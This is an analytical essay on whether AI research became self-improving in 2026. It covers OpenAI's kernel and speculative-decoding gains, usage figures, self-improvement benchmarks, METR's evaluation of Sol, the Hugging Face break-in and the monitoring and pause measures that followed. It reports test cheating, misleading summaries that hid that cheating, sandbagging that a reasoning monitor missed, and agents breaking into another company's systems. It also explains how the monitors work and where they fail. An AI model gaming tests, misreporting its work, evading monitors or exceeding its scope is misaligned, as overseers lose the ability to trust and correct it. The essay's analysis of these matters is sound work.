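Sol rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve customers. Together with Sol's other work on kernels, this cut the cost of serving the models by 20%. Kernels suit a coding agent well because a program can time each new version and compare its results with the old one's. OpenAI had also prepared for this work by training GPT-5.6 to write in Triton and Gluon, two programming languages for GPUs, and by investing in software that checks the kernels' arithmetic.

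The other improvement was to *speculative decoding*. A language model normally produces one token each time it runs through all its weights. Reading the weights from memory takes up much of each run, so checking several proposed tokens at once takes little longer than producing one. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model accepts the guesses before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself.

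If the draft model proposes *k* tokens and each has the same independent chance *a* of being acceptable, the average number of tokens from one run of the large model is

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

With four proposals and a 70% chance, that is about 2.8 tokens. Raising the chance to 80% gives about 3.4, an increase of 21%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a better draft model can speed up a large model without changing the large model.

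Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the size, structure and features of its own draft model. It then started and monitored the training, and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. This work made token generation more than 15% more efficient. It is better evidence of research ability than the Luna case, because Sol designed the experiments as well as running them. But the problem was narrow and had an obvious measure of success.

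A similar case was public before the podcast. *Introducing GPT-5.5*, a summary of that model's launch, reports that OpenAI's engineers used Codex to analyse customer traffic and write rules for dividing the model's work among GPUs, which made token generation more than 20% faster.

If serving costs fall by 20%, the same money pays for 25% more work, or about 44% more if the 15% gain is separate and the two multiply. The electrical power that OpenAI's computing runs on roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it grows by 25% in about two and a half months and by 44% in about four. Sol's work was therefore equivalent to about two and a half to four months of new data centres, at least for inference.

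Research benefits less. About half of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025, so a 20% saving there would free about a tenth of the total. If OpenAI gave all of that to research, research compute would grow by a fifth. But OpenAI also wrote that demand for its models was growing faster than capacity, so much of the freed compute probably went to serving customers.

This kind of self-improvement also has a limit. If a kernel keeps a chip busy 60% of the time, even a perfect replacement can get only 67% more work out of it, and that gain is available only once. Making Sol cheaper lets OpenAI afford to run more copies of it, but doesn't make it better at choosing what to optimise next. Runaway self-improvement requires each improvement to make the next one easier, whereas the easiest savings usually come first, leaving harder ones for later.

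There is also no measure of what people would have achieved by themselves. OpenAI describes its efficiency as the result of years of accumulated improvements, most of which its engineers must have made before Sol existed. Sol may have found in weeks what would have taken them months, or it may have done work they would have finished at about the same time.

### The September figures

OpenAI published its first detailed account of agents in its research organisation on 6 September, six weeks after the podcast. These are the main results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026):

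| Measure | Result by August 2026 | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | All the hours that agents ran, divided into eight-hour days |
| Median use | More than $600 a day | The researcher in the middle of the ranking by agent use, with tokens valued at the prices outside developers pay |
| 90th-percentile use | More than $7,000 a day | The researcher who used agents more than 90% of colleagues did, valued in the same way |
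| Experiments | The most since tracking began in January 2025 | Experiments per person who was actively running them |
| Requests for help | Falling | New posts per day in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support |

"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The figures cover most, but not all, agent use.

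The spending figures cover a different situation from the one in which Altman made his claim. Willison reads the chart as showing that median spending was about $150–165 a day into July, then climbed steeply to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that employees had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the rise may partly reflect a more useful model, but it may also partly reflect price, since the same number of tokens counts as more dollars if the new model has a higher list price.

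At Sol's July prices, $600 bought either 20 million tokens of output or 1.2 billion tokens of stored input, which an agent uses when it rereads its own history at each step. A researcher whose agents kept working on badly organised jobs could spend more than one whose agents finished quickly.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress, because OpenAI finds out what works by running them. OpenAI noted that the increase was correlated with the use of Codex, but also that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025. With more chips, researchers would run more experiments even if they wrote all the code by hand. A ten-minute test and a week-long run also count the same. August was unusual too, because new security restrictions on Astra had led researchers to move some of their compute to other models.

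The fall in requests for help is a modest measure, but probably the most convincing. Researchers had no obvious reason to stop asking their colleagues unless they were getting good answers elsewhere. OpenAI's staff said that agents were excellent at troubleshooting its research systems, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions had not moved to another channel staffed by people. Teams that held office hours for troubleshooting also had fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. Better documentation or more reliable systems could explain some of the fall in requests. An agent that answers at once saves the researcher a wait and the expert an interruption, though OpenAI didn't estimate the total time saved.

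Agents were also doing more kinds of work. OpenAI sorted the tokens agents used into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January, agents used most of their tokens on code for research and infrastructure. By August, token use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total.

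### Why 3.1 agent-workdays are not the work of 3.1 researchers

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays was the easiest to misread because it measured time rather than output. OpenAI called it "effort", but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, opened his article for *Fortune* by saying that agents now produce more than three days of "research output" for every day that the human researchers work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculated that agents ran for a combined 24.8 hours, often several at once, for every eight hours that a person worked.

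An hour of an agent's running time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's work. Agents often work faster than people, which would make the 3.1 figure an underestimate. But the total also includes failed attempts and work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. An agent that monitors a training run overnight may add a full workday to the total, even though a person would have checked the run only twice.

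If agents work at four times human speed, half of their running time goes into successful work, and half of that work was worth a researcher's time, then the 3.1 agent-workdays are worth 3.1 × 4 × ½ × ½ = 3.1 human days. If they instead work at human speed and only a fifth of the successful work was worth a researcher's time, they are worth 0.31 human days. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but neither is absurd, and the results differ by a factor of ten.

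Running agents in parallel adds more working time than results. Sol's "ultra" setting uses four agents, but it raised the Terminal-Bench score by only about three points, which is a useful gain but not four times as many completed tasks.

The average also hides large differences between researchers. If nine people in a group of ten each used one agent-workday a day and the tenth used 22, the average would be 3.1. OpenAI's spending figures suggest a similar pattern, since the 90th-percentile researcher used more than ten times as much as the median one. Most of the agents' time may therefore have gone to a few people's projects.

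Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long changes to Codex's public code would have taken an engineer without AI. It treats the estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built it differently. The same applies to an agent's running time, because people ask for more help when it becomes easier to get, and the extra requests are usually less valuable.

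The total still indicates the trend. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked, so the number of agent-workdays per human workday rose from less than one to three in a few months. When Altman spoke, the figure was probably between the two.

### The research intern and the automated researcher

In October 2025 Altman publicly set OpenAI the goals of building an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. In its September account, OpenAI said it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

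OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the results. The definition also has no success rate, so one could argue that agents "can" do three-day tasks if they complete some and fail at most. The Luna case is one example of success, on a job that would have taken two people about two weeks.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks had changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

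An agent that finishes about a third of one-day tasks by itself is unlikely to finish most three-day tasks by itself. OpenAI's claim to have an intern therefore depends on the qualifier "under human direction". That isn't unreasonable, since human interns need help too. But a researcher who has to step in on most of the long tasks saves much less time than one who can let the agent finish them.

The second goal matters more for the singularity. Kahn describes the automated researcher as a system that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI wants it to work under human supervision, so it would still fall short of full RSI. In September OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards this system, but it did not change the target date. On OpenAI's timetable, AI will take over choosing research questions about 20 months after Altman said the singularity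 had begun.

### What had changed by November

By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, four times the August figure. Running time less than doubled over the same period, so much of the rise in dollar value probably came from more expensive models or more intensive use of each agent, though a median and an average aren't strictly comparable.

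The quadrupling in about two months is consistent with *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, in which Emberson, writing for Epoch AI, fitted trend lines to the spending data. Growth at that pace can't continue for long, because after another year of monthly doubling each researcher would be using almost $10 million of tokens a day. A curve this steep is typical of people taking up a new tool, and it is weak evidence of how fast the research is going.

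The November account also reports a survey that comes closer to measuring the benefit. The median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the alternative is having no agents, this implies that 60% of the team with agents would get as much done as the whole team without them. Each person would be about 1.7 times as productive (1 divided by 0.6).

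That is a large effect, but far smaller than 5.7 agent-workdays might suggest. The 1.7 multiplier could also be too high, because the answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade and people have previously overestimated how much AI speeds them up. A team that loses 40% of its members may also lose less than 40% of its output, especially if it is short of chips, which would make the true multiplier lower. But 1.7 is close to other recent estimates, including the doubling that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code and the doubling in value that technical workers reported to METR.

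OpenAI also asked researchers where the ideas for its latest models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas that OpenAI sampled. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They still criticised the agents' research judgement, but one researcher said they had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

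The pretraining insight matters more for the self-improvement reading than any of the usage figures. Debugging, kernels and Luna's post-training were all work that people had already decided to do. An insight about pretraining can change the next model itself, and a better model might then have better insights. The evidence is thin, because it rests on interviews and "helped to generate" could mean anything from finding the idea to tidying it up. It also concerns a model that came out after Altman's July interview. The researchers still gave people the credit for GPT-6 Astra, the first major model OpenAI released after that interview.

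## Tests of whether the models can do AI research

OpenAI publishes a safety report, or system card, with each major model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, sixteen days before the podcast came out, reported that none of the three new models, Sol, Terra and Luna, reached the High threshold in AI self-improvement. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion when it previewed the models to a small group of partners. This was the public evidence most directly relevant to Altman's claim when he spoke, because it was his own company's judgement of how much its newest models could speed up AI research.

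### The High and Critical thresholds

The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the rules the company uses to track AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is included because AI that speeds up AI research could become harder for people to control.

A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which the framework equates with recursive self-improvement. One sign of this would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other would be a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

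Critical is therefore close to what Good described, while High describes an excellent assistant. If Sol fell short of High, it was a long way from full RSI. But an assistant as good as a bright, inexperienced engineer might still bring the next model forward by a few weeks, and the weaker version of the self-improvement reading requires little more than that. The verdict that Sol fell short of High also fits OpenAI's claim in September to have built an AI research intern, since an intern is normally less help than a mid-career engineer.

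OpenAI's November survey implied that agents made its researchers about 1.7 times as productive. Even if all of that gain turned into faster progress, it would be far short of the fivefold speed-up in the definition of Critical.

There are two reasons to be careful with the verdict. A High rating obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, so the company has some incentive to rate its models low. The definition also leaves OpenAI plenty of room for interpretation, because it concerns a model's effect on a whole research organisation, while the tests in the system card only measure how the model does on set tasks. Nobody knows exactly what score corresponds to a mid-career engineer's help.

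### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI introduced a new set of tests with GPT-5.6. Models were getting close to the maximum on one of the old ones, Monorepo-Bench, and another, OPQA, turned out to include problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. The launch post from OpenAI gives these scores:

| Test | What the agent has to do | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
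| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | Find and fix real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50% |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster | 9.69% | 14.5% | 1.66% | 2.65% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-train small open models | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
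| RSI Index | Combined score | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

The debugging test uses 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI thinks debugging may be an early sign of wider research ability. A bug can waste a lot of compute, and finding it often means searching through large amounts of information, which agents do well. Sol's score amounts to 28 of the 41 bugs and GPT-5.5's to 20 or 21. Sol is probably better, but the size of its lead is uncertain because, with so few bugs, chance could easily move either score by seven percentage points.

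These tasks are realistic, and an agent that can do two-thirds of them would save a researcher a meaningful amount of time. But people had already found every one of these bugs. The worst bugs in research are often those that nobody suspects, because the experiment runs normally and produces a plausible wrong answer. The test also includes six tasks that are closer to finding such bugs, in which the agent has to rediscover a model's bad behaviour or a faulty training environment without a hint about what to look for.

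On KernelGen 1P, Sol scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.5. The agent gets reference materials, a place to develop its kernel, and tests of correctness and speed. It has to beat an existing version without invalid shortcuts, such as moving the calculation to the computer's ordinary processor or faking the timings. The kernel runs on OpenAI's own hardware, so Sol had probably seen much less code for it than for Nvidia's chips. Its score suggests that it can learn to program unfamiliar hardware from documentation and experiment. The result also makes OpenAI's account of Sol's kernel work easier to believe.

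### Training a small model faster

The NanoGPT scores are much lower, and they need some arithmetic to interpret. The agent receives one H100 chip and a program that trains a small language model to a set level of quality. It has to change the program so that training takes less time. If the original program takes time *t*₀ and the new one takes *t*, then

score = (*t*₀ − *t*) / *t*₀

with a minimum of zero. The score is the fraction of the time saved, so the speed-up is

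*t*₀ / *t* = 1 / (1 − score)

If the original program took an hour, the results would look like this:

| | Score | Training time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.65% | 58.4 minutes | 1.03 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.69% | 54.2 minutes | 1.11 times |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.5% | 51.3 minutes | 1.17 times |
| Best human solution | 72.38% | 16.6 minutes | 3.62 times |

Sol's score is more than three and a half times GPT-5.5's, but its program would finish only about four minutes sooner. It would have to run more than three times as fast to match the best human solution. Sol's version adds 11% to the speed, while the human solution adds 262%, which is more than 20 times as much. The human solution also saves about seven and a half times as many minutes.

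The comparison is partly unfair to Sol. The human solution OpenAI links to is a November 2024 record from a public contest in which programmers build on one another's code, so it combines several people's ideas. Sol had to start from the baseline with limited time and compute. But the winning code has been public ever since, so a model could have learned its techniques during training. OpenAI also cautions that tuning a small training program doesn't demonstrate the ability to plan and run training at the frontier.

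Terra, a smaller and cheaper model, beat Sol on this test and scored slightly higher on PostTrainBench Lite. Small differences on these tests therefore don't reliably show which model is better at research.

### Designing a post-training recipe

In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent starts with a small open model that has only been pretrained. It has one H100 GPU, internet access and five hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The agent has to choose the training data and method, run the experiments and decide what to try next. OpenAI used three models and four benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, programming and the use of software tools.

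The score is the share of the gap that the agent closes between the raw model and a finished version that has already had post-training:

score = (*S*_trial − *S*_base) / (*S*_instruct − *S*_base)

Here *S*_base is the raw model's result, *S*_instruct the finished version's and *S*_trial the agent's. If the raw model gets 20% on a benchmark and the finished version gets 60%, an agent that reaches 40% scores 50%. An agent that matches or beats the finished version scores 100%. Another model checks for cheating, such as training on the benchmark's answers, and cheating scores zero.

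Sol closed about half of the gap on average. That is impressive for five hours on a single chip, although Sol had an easier goal than the developers of the finished model, who needed it to be good at many things. OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and could not yet reliably design a full recipe for different models and goals. With more reasoning effort, they sometimes tuned their work too closely to the evaluation. OpenAI called this "a poor research decision", and it also lowered their scores.

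When Sol post-trained Luna, it had most of a working configuration from OpenAI. Without one, it got only about halfway, on models far smaller than any OpenAI sells.

The system card describes a fifth test, MLE-Bench Revised, which the launch post leaves out of its table. It consists of 72 machine-learning problems in the style of Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. One is the Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. The agent can submit up to three attempts and see the score for each. OpenAI then ranks the result against strong solutions that it generated with extra compute, so a high score doesn't show that a model would beat human competitors.

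### The RSI Index

OpenAI's headline result was a rise of 16.2 points on the RSI Index, from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for Sol. OpenAI does not explain in the launch post how it weights the tests in the index. A plain average of Sol's four listed scores would be 47.3%, more than ten points below its reported index score.

No fixed set of weights on those four tests can produce the published figures. Luna scores 0.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the index, although GPT-5.5 did better on every test except debugging, so debugging would have to count for most of the total. The closest fit, roughly four-fifths debugging and one-fifth NanoGPT, would put Terra ahead of Sol, but the published index has Sol ahead. OpenAI must either include something else, perhaps MLE-Bench Revised, or convert the scores to another scale before combining them.

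The name is also misleading, because a score of 57.9% doesn't mean that Sol is 58% of the way to recursive self-improvement. Each test supplies the problem and a way to judge the answer, so a model could do very well on all five and still need people to tell it what to work on. No one can convert 16.2 points into weeks saved, either. OpenAI wrote beside the index that Sol was "accelerating internal research across the board", but the index can't show that because it measures skill at test tasks.

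The individual scores show a large improvement in debugging and kernels, where a capable engineer can make steady progress by searching and testing. The gap to the best human work was widest on NanoGPT, where the largest savings come from finding a better way to train.

### METR's three answers

OpenAI also gave METR early access to Sol, including its full reasoning and a version with fewer safety restrictions. METR (2026) published its findings on 26 June. It tried to measure Sol's time horizon, but the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating.

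METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR thinks the rate can depend on the wording of the tasks and prompts as well as on the model's own tendencies.

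| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs can give such different results because the success rate depends on how METR counts cheating. Suppose Sol attempts a long task four times, succeeding honestly once, failing honestly once and cheating twice. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR drops those runs, and 75% if cheating counts as success. The 50% time horizon could then be shorter than the task, equal to it or longer.

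Counting cheating as failure may underestimate Sol, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for tasks it completed by cheating. Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

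METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach Critical. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The inference is reasonable, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures. It also concerns Critical, a much higher threshold than High, so it doesn't independently confirm the system card's verdict.

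METR did the work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR said their review had not changed any of its conclusions. But it warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

Cheating also makes a model less useful for research. In an experiment described in the system card, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. Sol's summaries for the user often played down or omitted its cheating, although its reasoning had labelled the same methods as cheating. A researcher who believed such a summary could spend days building on a false result. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour METR saw may be a side effect of training the model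 to follow instructions and persist with difficult tasks.

### Ratings since July

OpenAI's verdict had not changed by late September. On 6 August it released updated versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT and again rated both below High. This rating adds no new evidence, because OpenAI did not repeat the self-improvement tests. It skipped them because the new Sol had performed about as well as the July version on several other measures.

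OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given that rating, but still below High in self-improvement. Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs, compared with 28 for Sol. OpenAI wrote that this was below its indicative threshold for High, so the threshold must be at least 33 bugs. Astra also did better than Sol on NanoGPT.

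Astra was close to the debugging threshold, and another improvement as large as the one from Sol to Astra could take a model past it. Passing the threshold wouldn't by itself require a High rating, because OpenAI's decision depends on more than one test.

The Critical rating makes it less likely that OpenAI was keeping the self-improvement rating low to avoid inconvenience. OpenAI had already encrypted Astra's weights, restricted access to them, set up monitoring that could alert staff to stop the model's work, and paused internal work that didn't comply with the new rules. A High rating in self-improvement would therefore probably have added little inconvenience.

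Newer models were not always better at research tasks. On 22 September OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the same system card and rated both below High. Each scored slightly lower than its GPT-5.6 predecessor on debugging, and GPT-6 Sol was also worse at writing kernels. A company whose models were steadily improving themselves could still release an occasional weaker model, especially among its cheaper ones, but a new version number is not evidence of such self-improvement.

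Astra reported failed work much more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI disabled the web-search tool and checked whether the model's final answer mentioned this. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention it 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%. That should make Astra a better research assistant even where it is no more skilled, because users can spend less time checking whether it did what it reported.

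A low test score is reliable evidence of low ability only if the model is trying. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on Monorepo-Bench, the coding test it had formerly used to measure self-improvement, and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught none of these cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to do this covertly. It had no evidence that Astra was holding back on the research tests, where its scores went up.

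## How much of the work people still direct

In OpenAI's tests of research ability, people have already chosen the task and decided how to score the answer. In the company's real research, people have to choose the projects, judge the results and stop the work if it goes wrong. An AI that did all of this by itself would be close to full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

In its September account of how its researchers use agents, OpenAI said that people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". OpenAI also published some data on how much planning the agents do and how often people have to help them.

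### Planning and intervention

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens that OpenAI's agents produced, but because plans are short, this is weaker evidence of human direction than it seems. If an agent used 1,000 tokens to decide that a team should switch to another training method, then wrote a million tokens of code to make the switch, planning would be only about 0.1% of its output, even though the agent had made the most important decision. The share would be small however much of the planning agents did. OpenAI's explicit statement that people set the priorities is better evidence, although the company has an interest in reassuring the public.

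Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study from June, before the podcast, looked at who makes the decisions instead. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. The users came from many occupations, so the findings may not describe AI research very well. If the same pattern holds there, human expertise still matters, because a good researcher gets more out of an agent than a poor one does.

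OpenAI's intervention data are more informative than its token data. Over the six months before the September account, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Leaving out the uncertain cases probably makes agents look more independent than they are. When an agent fixes a bug, the classifier can detect that the program now runs. But if an agent concludes from a messy experiment that a new training method is promising, nobody may know for months whether it was right. Tasks like the experiment are more likely to be left out of the data, and they are also the ones where an agent is most likely to need a researcher's judgement.

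However, the figure doesn't mean that half of the successes would have been failures without intervention. An intervention might save a project from a serious mistake, or it might only give the agent permission to continue. A researcher watching closely may also correct an error that the agent would have found by itself.

People seem to be intervening less during these tasks, since the share that agents completed without help more than doubled between March and October. A researcher who used to correct an agent three times a day and now reads its report in the evening directs less of the work, but still chooses the task and decides what to do with the answer.

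### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

"Led" here means that Claude did more than write the code, though it worked under human supervision. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging by May, but a model can write nearly all of a program that a person designed. The same article describes how Anthropic's employees progress. New ones carry out a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves.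 The most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

An AI that leads supervised work most plausibly belongs at the middle level, where it decides how to reach a goal but people can still choose the goal. Claude would then be more than an assistant on about a quarter of the work, but it would not be a researcher that runs its own programme.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, which makes it possible to assess far more work than people could read. But the models may share blind spots with the agents they assess. A rater that sees only written records would also miss a spoken conversation in which two researchers decided what the project should be.

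Claude's share of projects can also rise without people leading any fewer. If people lead 99 projects and Claude leads one, Claude's share is 1%. If Claude then takes on 34 more projects that nobody had time for, its share rises to 26%, although people still lead the same 99. Anthropic might learn a lot from the extra projects, or they might not have been worth a person's time.

The increase from 1% to 26% in six months is still striking, but it should not be extrapolated. It means doubling about every 1.3 months, and at that pace Claude would have led all of Anthropic's research by about the beginning of November. But between August and October, METR, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training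 a model, according to a summary by the website Globaia. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life".

METR's assessment has its own weakness, because readers can't check most of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, so that they could check the models' ratings against their own.

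Anthropic's 26% is compatible with OpenAI's minimal share for planning. Anthropic estimated how much of the work Claude led, while OpenAI measured what kind of text its agents produced. An agent could lead a project and still use nearly all of its tokens to write code.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, four days before the podcast came out, that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, for the German broadcaster DW). Some reporters treated the break-in as evidence for his claim about the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited it as the reason it was easy to see why Altman "might have a point".

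Brian Jackson, the Info-Tech analyst, objected that people had set the models' task and that OpenAI could still shut the models down. He is right on both points, but setting a goal gives people less control than it might seem to. OpenAI's staff chose the goal, but the models pursued it by means that nobody wanted. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the models had kept to one boundary they had learned, against manipulating people, but had clearly failed to avoid other out-of-scope actions.

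The same thing can happen in ordinary research. If a researcher asks for a higher test score and the agent gets it by exploiting a bug, as Sol did in METR's tests, the researcher set the goal only in name. To direct research, people have to notice when an agent has solved a different problem from the one they meant, which gets harder as the work gets longer and more technical.

Riemer and Peter objected that models do not learn while in use, so the one that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards and "learned nothing from what it did". Software outside the model stores its goal and feeds it back in at every step, so nothing happens if someone removes the software and the prompt.

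All of this is true, and it is a good answer to anyone who thought the break-in was an AI waking up. It is a much weaker answer to the view that AI is improving itself, because a model with fixed weights can still help build a better successor.

Their stronger point is that every improvement is part of a process that people started. But starting a process is a small part of directing it. If someone pressed a button and came back a year later to find five new generations of models, that would still be an intelligence explosion, even though a person started it. The share of decisions that people make along the way matters much more.

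Research can get faster while people still make all of the important decisions. Suppose a project takes ten weeks. People spend two of them choosing the question and judging the result, and the other eight go on writing code and running experiments. If agents cut the eight weeks to three and people still spend two weeks on their part, the project takes five weeks and research goes twice as fast. If better agents cut the three weeks to one, the project takes three weeks and research goes more than three times as fast as it did at first.

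*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument from the history of AI. Past advances, such as the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet model that learned from it, took researchers much effort and many dead ends. Anything that makes people better at research, including AI that works with them, should therefore bring the next advance sooner.

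But none of this would be full RSI. In the example, the project can never take less than two weeks, because people still need that long for the choosing and judging. Full RSI would remove that limit by having the AI do that work too. The objections from Jackson and from Riemer and Peter are therefore good reasons to reject the strongest version of Altman's claim, but they don't rule out the weaker one, in which AI speeds up research that people direct.

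Riemer and Peter also argue that AI can't "surpass" human intelligence because no single scale measures both. Pachocki agrees that the two kinds of intelligence aren't directly comparable, but replies in effect that this doesn't matter much, because an AI only has to surpass enough human abilities to be very useful or very dangerous. Similarly, a model could be better than people at choosing AI experiments even if it can't cook dinner or understand grief.

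### Stopping the models

OpenAI's response to the break-in is the best evidence that people could still stop the work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran isolated programs for training, then restored it with significant restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release.

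So when the podcast came out on 25 July, OpenAI had just switched off part of its training system, though it disclosed these details only in August and September. The company would have found that hard to do in the middle of a runaway process.

The pause was limited. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported that other research and product work had also continued, but that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety.

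Being able to stop a model is also of little use to people who don't know that they should. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI could shut the models down, as Jackson said, but it did so 23 days later, after they had broken into another company.

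OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff need a reason to let a suspicious run continue. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An agent can do a lot in an hour, but this is much better than 23 days.

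The new system relies heavily on AI to tell people when to step in. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it monitors. People could hardly do this monitoring themselves, since agents at OpenAI already run for more hours than its researchers work. Human control therefore depends on how well the monitors work, and Pachocki wrote that one of the main methods, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. He expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence people have in monitoring.

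OpenAI tightened control again on 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities, and allowed researchers to run it only in more secure environments. Astra had played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the following week, the allocation of GPUs to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

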